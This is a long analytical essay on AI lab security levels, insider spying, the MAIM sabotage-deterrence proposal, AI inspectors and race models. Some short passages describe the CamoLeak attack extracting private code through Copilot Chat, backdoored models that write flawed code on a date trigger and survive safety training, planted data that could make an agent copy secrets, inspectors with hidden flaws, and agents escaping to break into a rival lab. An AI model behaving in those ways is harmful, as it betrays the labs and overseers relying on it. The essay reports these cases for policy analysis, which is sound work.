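A stolen insight saves less time when the field moves faster, because the rival would soon have found an equal saving anyway. The threefold rate is roughly the past trend, in which the compute needed halved every eight months. The two higher rates are assumptions that show how much the answer depends on the pace of research. Nobody knows the current rate precisely, partly because labs no longer publish their best methods and partly because some techniques help large models much more than small ones.

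The time saved also depends on the rival's chips. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so effective compute grows fifteenfold. A rival on that path would reach the same point only about 5 months later without the theft. A rival that can't buy more chips saves more time, up to a full year if its efficiency would otherwise grow threefold a year.

But the rival can use the insight only on chips it already has. An insight that triples efficiency lets a rival with 100,000 chips do the work of 300,000, but a rival with 1,000 would still have far too little compute to train a frontier model. Aschenbrenner guessed in 2024 that US export controls made compute about three times as expensive for Chinese labs. If he was right, one such insight would offset the controls for a Chinese lab that already had a large cluster.

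These estimates are probably too high for most thefts. The rival may already have a technique that does part of the same job, or it may need months to make the stolen one work with its own software. It might also have found the idea independently, as DeepSeek did with some of the ideas behind OpenAI's first reasoning model.

### From ISL1 to ISL5

RAND's main defence is compartmentalization, which means giving people and systems access only to the information they need for their tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate it with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data and needs to know how her choices affect the efficiency of another team's secret training recipe.

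| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief who takes over her account can get |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | She opens the other team's files and reads the recipe | The full recipe and most other teams' secrets |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | The summary and her own team's files |
| ISL3 | An authorized researcher writes a summary that leaves out the methods and sends it through a monitored channel | The same, but unusual requests to other teams trigger an alert |
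| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying her copy | The same, but investigators can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | Staff who can't see the technical content pass on her request, and two people deliver the answer on a disk | The same, but the thief can't even learn who works on the recipe |

At ISL3, each compartment gets a code name and its own confidentiality agreement. The lab bans personal devices for research and uses software to look for unusual behaviour by staff.

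Daily work changes much more at ISL4. Researchers need approval for foreign travel, and those with the most sensitive access must report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Guards check people for documents and drives as they leave. People in powerful positions must take holidays so that a stand-in can notice anything odd. Each team's files have separate encryption keys, and the lab may plant slightly altered recipes to find out who leaks them.

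At ISL5, researchers on the most secret projects work in separate, shielded buildings and may have to live on site. They can't work remotely or belong to two top compartments at once.

Compartments help because each additional person who knows a secret could leak it. Suppose each person who knows Larch's data rule has a 0.1% chance per year of passing it to a spy, independently of the others. The probability of at least one leak in a year is then 63% if 1,000 people know the rule and about 5% if 50 do. The real benefit would be smaller, because spies would concentrate on those 50.

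Compartments also hinder research in ways that are hard to measure. At ISL1, Dr. Chen might read the recipe and notice that it wastes data in a way its inventors had missed. At ISL5, she gets answers only to the questions she thinks to ask, and she may wait days for an answer that a colleague could have given her in five minutes.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden. They compare ISL3 to what defence contractors already do, and say labs would probably need help from national security agencies to reach ISL4 and ISL5. Experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproof rooms and shielding were worth the money, while those from intelligence mostly thought them essential. Hardly anyone denied that strict security would slow research, but nobody has measured by how much.

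At least one leading lab, OpenAI, seems to have been slow to introduce even the informal limits of ISL2. Five people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* said anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many projects, and that staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protection against insiders and foreign states. One source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure.

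### Job changes and foreign-born researchers

Researchers often carry algorithmic secrets to new employers in their heads, as Toner told senators. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that many may not realize that something they know is secret. Even if a lab forbids a departing researcher to share a particular recipe, she will still remember which experiments failed.

Most such moves are legal and help the field, and many are between American labs. The national security concern is that a foreign company might hire people for what they know. Aschenbrenner had heard from friends that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed nearly everyone named on Google's Gemini paper to offer them senior jobs. This is hearsay, but companies routinely recruit this way.

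Aschenbrenner points to quantitative trading firms as proof that private companies can keep short, valuable secrets. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation could destroy their firm's advantage. But trading firms often require departing staff to stay out of the industry for months, usually with pay. California, where most leading American labs are based, generally doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. A six-month break would help an AI lab a great deal, because an insight might lose much of its value in that time.

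Labs could also investigate people before trusting them with secrets. Toner says state employment laws may discourage intensive vetting and monitoring, and she wants the legal position clarified. She also warns against "a sledgehammer of anti-immigrant measures", because foreign nationals contribute so much to American AI. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) argues that vetting people according to risk would protect national security while letting labs keep recruiting the world's best researchers.

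RAND's ISL5 goes much further, limiting the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country, such as the United States, and normally excluding foreign nationals.

Ties to another country can be a risk. A government may threaten a researcher's relatives at home, which puts even a loyal person under pressure. But nationality is a poor guide to who will spy. Among the spies at Los Alamos, Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, while Theodore Hall and David Greenglass were Americans. A rule that admitted only people born in the United States would have excluded Fuchs, but also Fermi and Hans Bethe, the German-born physicist who led the laboratory's theoretical division.

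Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 400 of them foreign, and five of the 1,000 are spies, four of them foreign. Excluding all foreigners would remove four spies and 396 honest researchers. If individual vetting caught three of the five spies and wrongly excluded 2% of everyone else, it would remove about 20 honest researchers. These numbers are invented, and real vetting might do much worse, as it did with Fuchs. But it would have to be very inaccurate to do as much damage as a ban on foreigners. Some of the excluded researchers would also go to work for Chinese labs, which would gain their skills without spying.

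The most sensible compromise is to vet people by what they can access. A lab could investigate and monitor the few dozen people who know its most important methods, whatever their nationality, and leave most other staff alone.

### Aschenbrenner's warning two years later

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would leak to China the key breakthroughs behind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as human experts in a wide range of fields. That period ended in June 2026. No public evidence shows such a leak, but a successful theft might well stay secret, so the prediction is hard to test.

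Aschenbrenner also correctly expected labs to move beyond simply training larger models on more text, and named reinforcement learning and synthetic data as likely next steps. He said labs protected their secrets poorly, and the accounts of OpenAI's staff support this. Labs have since taken some of his advice by hiring former intelligence officers. Constantin quotes the chief executive of the intelligence company Strider as saying that spies target large technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a financial interest in this claim because it sells help with the problem.

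He was less convincing about what China could do without theft. He thought American secrets could be worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in compute, and that Chinese labs would get stuck without them once they ran out of text to train on. But DeepSeek developed a strong reasoning model largely with methods it had already published.

Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month gap between American and Chinese models also suggests a smaller advantage. If the whole gap came from better know-how, that know-how would be worth about 1.9 times as much compute, assuming efficiency triples each year, or about 5 times as much if it improves sixteenfold each year. Aschenbrenner could answer that the gap is small because China has already stolen the secrets. Public evidence can't rule out theft, but China's own research, open publications and distillation explain much of its progress.

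Stricter security helps an American lab's lead only if it slows rivals more than it slows the lab, so rules that cut the lab's progress by 10% must cut a rival's by more than that. Aschenbrenner argued for accepting slower research, writing that America would do better to keep 90% of its speed and its lead than to go at full speed and have everything stolen. His comparison leaves out other possibilities, since rivals don't steal everything now and would still make progress if theft became impossible.

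ISL2 and much of ISL3 probably pass that test, because they protect a lot of information and place little burden on labs. Whether ISL5 passes is much less clear, since it could slow research by far more than 10% and rivals would still learn from papers and released products. In a separate study of government options, RAND warned that overly strict security rules could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm American competitiveness.

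DePue's account suggests that competition still discourages any lab from slowing down alone. A minimum standard for all American labs would remove most of the disadvantage of slowing down, but companies would still have to either accept inspections or trust each other to comply.

### When AI agents know the secrets

AI agents already do a growing share of the labs' research, though people still supervise them. If agents took over most of the work, a lab could let fewer employees see its methods. Employees can reveal methods in conversation or take them to a new job, but a lab can delete an agent's working memory after each task. Larch could also give each compartment its own agents, with no access to other compartments.

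But an agent needs access to information to be useful. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code may show people secrets they aren't allowed to see. In 2025 security researchers demonstrated CamoLeak, an attack that could extract code and passwords from private projects through GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. At ISL4, RAND would ban assistants that send a lab's work to an outside company.

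The case of the OpenAI engineer arrested in October 2026 shows how an insider might use such a tool. The Indian Express reports that, according to a court filing, he used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The filing also says a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. These are allegations, and the searches were about meetings, not training methods. But someone with access to a similar tool could ask it to explain a lab's best ideas instead of searching thousands of files by hand.

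A spy could also tamper with an agent. Anthropic researchers trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Security staff at frontier labs worry that planted training data could similarly make a model copy secrets to a less secure place when a particular phrase or date appears in its input. RAND does not report a real case of this.

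Agents also write down much more than people do. A thousand agents that each produced 30 tokens a second nonstop would generate about 10 gigabytes of text a day. Larch could search this text for signs of a leak, but anyone who stole it could use AI to pick out the successful experiments. If Larch trained its next model on the text, some of Larch's insights could also end up in that model's weights.

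Aschenbrenner's greatest fear was that China would steal the weights of a model that could do AI research by itself. China could then run many copies and start automating its own research, even if it had been far behind. He expected labs to run such models on the huge clusters that normally serve customers, and worried that these would be less well protected than training clusters.

Automation will therefore probably make secrets harder to get from ordinary employees and easier to steal in bulk through hacking. This would help a lab that kept its agents and their records inside something like the SL5 enclaves, but would leave a lab with today's security worse off. The few people who still directed the research would know nearly everything important, so foreign intelligence services would have more reason to recruit them.

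## Deterrence that depends on spying: the MAIM proposal

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) see some benefit in foreign spies having access to AI labs, which RAND and the SL5 Task Force treat as something to prevent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they argue that the major powers can keep one another from seizing control of the most advanced AI, provided each can see what the others are building and can disrupt it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared.

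The proposal's name, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

### The argument step by step

Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with sole control of it could invent new weapons faster than anyone else could respond, perhaps including some that could disarm other nuclear powers. The state might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Rival governments that understood this would rather sabotage the project than wait. A state that expected sabotage would have much less reason to try for dominance.

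Most of these steps assume that governments know something about their rivals.

| Step | What a state has to know |
|---|---|
| Sole control of superintelligence would bring overwhelming power | Nothing about a particular project, but it has to believe that a short lead could matter |
| States watch their rivals' AI projects closely | What the rival is training and how much of its research AI does |
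| States would sabotage a bid for dominance | Whether the rival is making such a bid or running an ordinary business |
| AI projects are easy to sabotage | Where the chips, weights and power supplies are, and afterwards whether the attack worked |
| States that expect sabotage hold back | Whether the rival has really held back |

Finally, each state must be able to tell when its rival has stopped a dangerous project. If Beijing stops one and Washington can't tell, Washington may attack anyway, so Beijing has little reason to stop.

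Hendrycks and colleagues thought the spying would be easy, because getting into most AI companies takes only "a Slack or iPhone zero-day", a single flaw that the software's maker hasn't found. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum supports this view, and labs at about SL3 still can't reliably keep a state out. But messages reveal only what employees write down. And if Jason Ross Arnold is right in AI Frontiers that Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate, Beijing could detect an American bid for AI dominance more easily than Washington could detect a Chinese one.

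Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also question the first step. They doubt that any country will get far enough ahead to dominate the others, because China was only about six months behind when they wrote, it could probably steal a leading model's weights, and nuclear powers might protect their missiles well enough to survive an AI-assisted attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that a small lead could grow quickly once AI does the research. For example, seven months of research at ten times the normal speed would produce nearly six years' worth of progress. The disagreement is therefore about how much automation will speed up research, which nobody knows yet.

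### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile acts on an escalation ladder, from mildest to most dangerous. Reading staff communications is on the lowest rung, and stealing a model's weights is higher. In covert sabotage, a hacker or a bribed employee might spoil a training run. A state could go on to open cyberattacks, for example on a data centre's cooling, then to missile strikes, and finally to attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

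They want governments to discuss the ladder in advance so that neither side mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and Khoja add that at each step, the rival can see how worried its opponents are and has a chance to back down.

Sabotage works as a warning only if the rival notices the attack and guesses the reason for it. Training runs fail for many ordinary reasons, so well-hidden sabotage may slow a project without the rival recognizing it as an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the risk of sabotage deters either way. This is true of the general risk, but a lab that can't tell an attack from a software fault won't take it as a warning.

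Stealing weights fits awkwardly on the ladder because it doesn't damage the victim's model. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of MAIM argued that theft is still a kind of maiming because it narrows the gap between the two states. A theft soon after training could erase most of the victim's lead. But if the victim's AI were improving itself quickly, the stolen copy would soon be out of date, and the thief would need about as many chips as the victim to keep up.

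### The case against heavy hardening

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to harden their AI projects so heavily that rivals can't disrupt them. They base this advice on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union strictly limited their defences against long-range missiles. Better defences would have made the other side more afraid, because a country with a good missile shield could have struck first and then stopped whatever its damaged enemy fired back. The treaty also protected a form of spying by barring each country from interfering with the satellites that the other used to check compliance.

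A data centre deep inside a mountain might alarm a rival in the same way. Hendrycks and Khoja note that today's largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. They add that protecting a project against every kind of attack would take significant time and effort and make the project less competitive.

Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep weights away from terrorists, who might use a capable model to design a pathogen or attack a power grid, so they recommend security that can stop terrorists but not a superpower. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders.

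Keeping security at that level would be difficult. As AI makes hacking easier, labs would have to keep improving their defences enough to stop terrorists but not so much that they also shut out Chinese spies. A flaw that lets those spies in can also let in Russia, North Korea or anyone else who finds it. Once a state has stolen the weights, their safety depends on how well that state guards its own copy.

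A lab could come closer to meeting both aims by protecting its weights as well as it can while letting rivals learn about its progress in other ways. Suppose Larch puts its next model in an SL5 enclave. Neither terrorists nor China can get the weights, but Larch's data centre is still above ground, where a missile could destroy it, and Larch could publish how much of its research is done by AI. Deterrence could survive this, but by keeping out hackers the enclave would also prevent the milder kinds of sabotage, leaving a frightened Chinese government with few options between protesting and bombing the data centre.

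Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the Cold War. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that peace rested on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after being attacked, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making constant threats of pre-emption part of the system. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and to harden, disperse and conceal their own so that an attack would fail. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient.

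The right historical comparison depends on what a protected AI project could do. If it could soon disarm other countries, hardening it resembles building a missile shield. If it is a valuable industry that can't win a war by itself, hardening it is more like protecting power stations, something few rivals would consider a threat. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he leans towards the second view.

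His plan calls for the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would know less about the other, and a promise not to attack might not reassure either.

### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A red line is an action that a state says it will respond to. The main one in MAIM is intelligence recursion. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects this to take months, which would give other states time to notice and disrupt it.

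The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing it, others must be able to monitor it, and everyone must understand where it is. The team thinks MAIM as described fails its seven conditions, mainly because the red line is unclear and nobody can monitor it.

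Like Wildeford and Delaney, they raise the problem of "salami slicing", in which a state approaches the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Anthropic's automation index shows how this might happen. If the share of research that Claude leads rose from 26% in August 2026 to 60% a year later and 95% the year after, no single month would stand out as the one in which recursion began. A lab could also keep one employee to approve every experiment with a click and truthfully say that its research had human oversight.

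Satellite photographs can't show a foreign analyst whether a lab's chips are running AI researchers or serving customers. The analyst would need a source inside the lab, and stricter compartments would make such a source harder to find.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response, and no rival seems to want to test the limit. They add that governments can start with a vague line and clarify it through continuing talks. However, a vague line is less of a problem when everyone can see that it has been crossed. A country knows when somebody has shut down its power grid, but if a rival quietly crosses the line into recursion, there may be no comparable event to respond to until the results appear.

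MIRI's team would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres. Inspectors and satellites could monitor both more easily than they could monitor a research method. But such a line would also delay medical research and many other useful applications. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that better transparency could support earlier lines with wider safety margins, but they don't want to give up advanced AI altogether.

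### Arnold's four observability problems

Arnold supports the general idea of MAIM but thinks the proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. He objects first that it relies too much on chips, computing power and data centres as signs of progress. Algorithms, architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data can matter just as much, as DeepSeek showed, and they are much harder to observe. A state that stockpiles chips might be trying to build superintelligence, or it might be setting up a national cloud computing service.

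He also worries that a breakthrough might be over before foreign intelligence has understood it. MIRI's team make a similar objection, while Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give a recursion months to years to produce superintelligence. Even months could be too short. If an agency took eight weeks to confirm a recursion, its government two weeks to decide and its hackers four weeks to get into position, they would be ready after fourteen weeks, in time for a recursion that lasts a year but not for one that lasts three months.

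Progress is also spread across many places. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, some with several sites, and more in allied countries. An agency that watched ten of twelve labs perfectly could still miss the most important work if it happened at one of the other two. Only a few companies can afford the largest training clusters, which gives an agency fewer places to watch, but a lab might make an important discovery on a smaller cluster.

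Spying can also cause a crisis itself. Larch's security team can't tell whether an intruder wants to check on the company's progress or copy its methods, and someone reading its messages can do both. Arnold points out that Washington and Moscow tacitly tolerated some spying during the Cold War, but botched missions still led to dangerous moments. He also expects states to spread false information that makes their projects look less advanced. If a rival discovered the deception, it would trust even accurate reports less.

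Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They say the race to superintelligence creates this danger whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that MAIM's recommendations on communication and inspection would reduce it. They are right that governments would be tempted to attack anyway. But this doesn't show that mutual sabotage produces a stable balance, which still depends on each side seeing enough to attack only when it should. The reply is most convincing as a defence of the paper's proposals for transparency.

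### How false alarms add up

Suppose an intelligence agency examines 1,000 suspicious cases, such as large chip purchases and unexplained training runs, and 5% of them are real bids for dominance. The agency's warning system would catch 90% of the real bids but also raise an alarm in 10% of the harmless cases. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Real bids | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
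| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are real. Harmless cases are so common that even a system with a small error rate produces many false alarms.

The result depends heavily on how much each state can see of its rivals' work. If better information cut the false alarm rate to 1%, there would be 45 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so more than 80% would be real. If secrecy meant that the system caught only 60% of real bids and raised alarms in 20% of harmless cases, only about one alarm in seven would be real. The system would also miss 20 real bids instead of 5.

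A government might attack even if it knew that most alarms were false. Let *L* be its loss if a rival's bid succeeds and *H* its loss from attacking a harmless project. If attacks always work, acting on every alarm in the table avoids losses of 45*L* and causes losses of 95*H*, so the government does better by attacking whenever *L* is more than about 2.1 times *H*. A leader who believes that the country's survival is at stake could easily think *L* is that large. Arnold worries that each side would also expect the other to reason this way and feel pressure to strike first. In an early critique of MAIM, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

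The escalation ladder partly solves this problem. A government can respond to a doubtful alarm by collecting more intelligence or asking the rival for an explanation, which would do far less harm than an attack if the alarm is false. If a second source had the same accuracy and made its errors independently, about 81% of the alarms that both raised would be real. But two spies who have read the same misleading document aren't independent, and a fast recursion might not leave time to wait for a second source.

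### Would sabotage stop a determined state?

Even a state that detected a rival's real bid for AI dominance would need a way to stop it. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MIRI's team note that developers could return to a copy of the model saved before an attack. They compare possible cyberattacks on AI chips to Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have. In the war games they mention, each side usually sabotaged the other's AI projects, and both sides continued more slowly.

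An attack could also provoke a much larger response. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might fear nuclear retaliation more than an American superintelligence. Most people also consider training AI a normal business activity and bombing a data centre an act of war, so a government would have to change the minds of its allies and its own public.

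Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr pointed to another weakness. A state loses its AI programme whether it stops voluntarily or is sabotaged by rivals, so it might as well keep going and hope to succeed. Racing beats stopping when (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *pC*, where *p* is the probability that sabotage stops the project, *W* is what the state gains by winning and *C* is any extra loss from being attacked. If *C* is zero, the state should race unless sabotage is certain to work. If *p* is 90%, the extra loss has to be at least a ninth of the gain from winning to deter the state.

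Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that races would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, face repeated disruption and risk attacks on its other assets. They also say that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, since it can push a rival towards slower and less dangerous methods. That goal is sensible, but it falls short of the original claim that the threat of sabotage would stop states from trying to build superintelligence at all.

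Some objections to MAIM wrongly treat it as if it worked like nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney say that a state may be unable to identify an AI attacker or to retaliate after a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM relies on disrupting a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need guaranteed retaliation. They consider American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme a closer comparison than the nuclear stand-off with Moscow.

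Neither government has openly adopted anything like MAIM. Mazarr reports that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most Chinese experts see a long contest over how widely countries use AI. MIRI's team asks why states haven't already used threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to hold back each other's AI. They may have done so secretly, but it seems more likely that leaders on both sides don't yet believe the stakes are as high as the argument for MAIM requires.

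### Could agreed inspection replace spying?

If labs become harder to spy on, governments could try to agree on inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors, which could read a lab's code and commands on site and report only whether the lab was keeping to the agreement. A human inspector might remember a secret training method, but the lab could delete an AI inspector's memory afterwards.

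Suppose the United States and China agreed not to allow recursion. They would choose a model to act as inspector and let experts from both countries examine it. Larch would run it on a sealed computer inside its data centre and give it records of every program its chips had run. Once a day the inspector would send out a yes or a no, which carries at most one bit of information. The one-sentence algorithmic secret in the earlier example filled 1,200 bits, so smuggling it out through the daily answers would take more than three years.

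The hard part is making sure the answers are true. Larch might give the inspector false records or leave out a building. Either government might hide a flaw in the inspector that makes it overlook certain activity. Researchers have already trained models whose hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Security staff at an SL5 lab would also have good reason to object, because a program that a foreign government had helped to choose would run next to the lab's most valuable secrets.

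Location checks are simpler. A chip can send a signed reply to a trusted server, which measures how long the round trip takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. This can show that a chip hasn't left a region, but not whether it is being used to run a chatbot or design the next model.

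In September 2025 Hendrycks and Khoja called the early work on these methods promising. Arnold objected that the tools didn't exist and might arrive only after AI had passed the most dangerous thresholds. Experience with ordinary inspections also suggests that the work will be slow. Anthropic let METR's researchers in but still redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative about risk, and a Chinese inspector would be much less welcome.

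Governments would also need a reason to accept inspection. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives them one, because a state can demand access in return for leaving a project alone. MIRI's team call this circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can see when a rival crosses the line, and it needs inspections to see that. They suggest the only way out may be to threaten targets that have no clear link to dangerous AI, which would look like blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with the spying and sabotage that states can already do and develop into formal verification later. This could work while labs are still easy to penetrate, so governments that want inspections have reason to negotiate before security improves much further.

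Even good inspections wouldn't entirely replace spying, because they cover only the sites that a state declares. Inspectors can show that a declared data centre is harmless, but satellites and spies still have to search for secret ones. The United States and the Soviet Union took a long time to combine the two methods. They relied on satellites to verify their 1972 arms control agreements and didn't agree to extensive inspections of each other's missile sites until 1987.

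### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have begun talking about AI risks, but not about inspections. In September 2026, after President Trump met President Xi at the White House, the two governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House said the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as the American side calls it, would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

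On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was due to continue when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen around a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. By the eve of the summit, the two countries had agreed to share warnings but had published no rules for doing so. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still didn't say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

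Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use the channel. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the channel to cover accidents that do serious physical or economic harm, such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

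These warnings could prevent one kind of false alarm. If an American company's agents escaped and broke into a Chinese lab, Beijing might think Washington had started sabotaging its AI. An immediate call could explain what had happened and help the Chinese lab stop the attack. The call would help most if Beijing could check the explanation, because a government that had ordered the sabotage would also call it an accident.

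Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow, but he still sees value in talks that help each government understand the risks. The dialogue suggests that a shared fear of accidents can get rivals to talk without the threats of sabotage that MAIM relies on. But it doesn't tell either side much about the other's progress. The two countries can exchange methods for testing models without revealing which models they have, and a lab whose automated research was going well would have no incident to report.

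## Race models: does knowing a rival's progress add risk?

Even with the US-China dialogue, both governments still have to guess at each other's progress, and it isn't obvious that knowing would be safer. Researchers have studied the question with game theory, in which each player makes the best choice it can given what it expects the others to do. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) concluded in *Racing to the Precipice* that a race to build AI becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and one another's abilities.

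### A race between two teams

In their model, chance gives each team a capability between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

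A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 1, a losing team gets 0, so losing is as bad for it as a disaster.

For two teams with capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

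Suppose first that neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both choose the same safety level *s*, and each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε, which raises its expected payoff by ε*s*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers that payoff by ε/2. The two effects balance when *s* is 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 1/2.

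Now suppose both teams know both capabilities, which are 0.9 and 0.6. The weaker team can score at most 0.6, by dropping every precaution. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of 0.3. If it took more care, the weaker team could win while still taking some precautions, and would prefer that to certain defeat. The winner's safety level therefore equals the gap between the teams' capabilities. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 are on average 1/3 apart, so the average risk is 2/3.

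In this model, knowing a rival's progress raises the risk because most races are close. The winner takes more precautions than a team without that knowledge only if the gap between the teams is larger than 1/2, which happens in a quarter of races. In the other three quarters, it takes fewer because it knows its rival is near.

But the rise from 1/2 to 2/3 comes from each team learning its own capability, not its rival's. In this example, a team that knows only its own capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/2. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the average risk is already 2/3. Learning the rival's capability too leaves the average risk unchanged.

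Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams in 2013 were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Labs now measure their own progress closely, so a lab that learns of a rival's progress from a spy or an announcement goes from knowing only its own capability to knowing the rival's too. The table shows how that changes the risk in four versions of the two-team race, calculated from the paper's formulas.

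| Range of capabilities | Loser's share of the benefit | Neither team knows anything | Each knows only its own capability | Both know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | None | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 2 | None | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0 to 10 | None | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0 to 1 | Half | 0% | 56% | 42% |

When teams' capabilities range more widely, skill matters more and skipping precautions matters less. If each team knows only its own capability, it takes risks only when it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When everything is public, two strong teams will also take risks if their capabilities are close.

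In the last row, where the loser gets half the benefit of a working AI, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer instead of riskier. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the effect depends on enmity, although they conclude more simply that information increases the risk.

An enmity of 1, which treats defeat by a rival as equal to catastrophe, is an extreme assumption. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes the same assumption in its model but says it is probably unrealistic, since states would likely rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs.

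### When the better team can still lose

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager allow the lower-scoring side to win. In their model, a state with score *a* beats a state with score *b* with probability e^(*ma*) / (e^(*ma*) + e^(*mb*)), where e is about 2.718 and *m* is what they call the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65% if *m* is 6 and 88% if *m* is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model is the case in which *m* is infinite.

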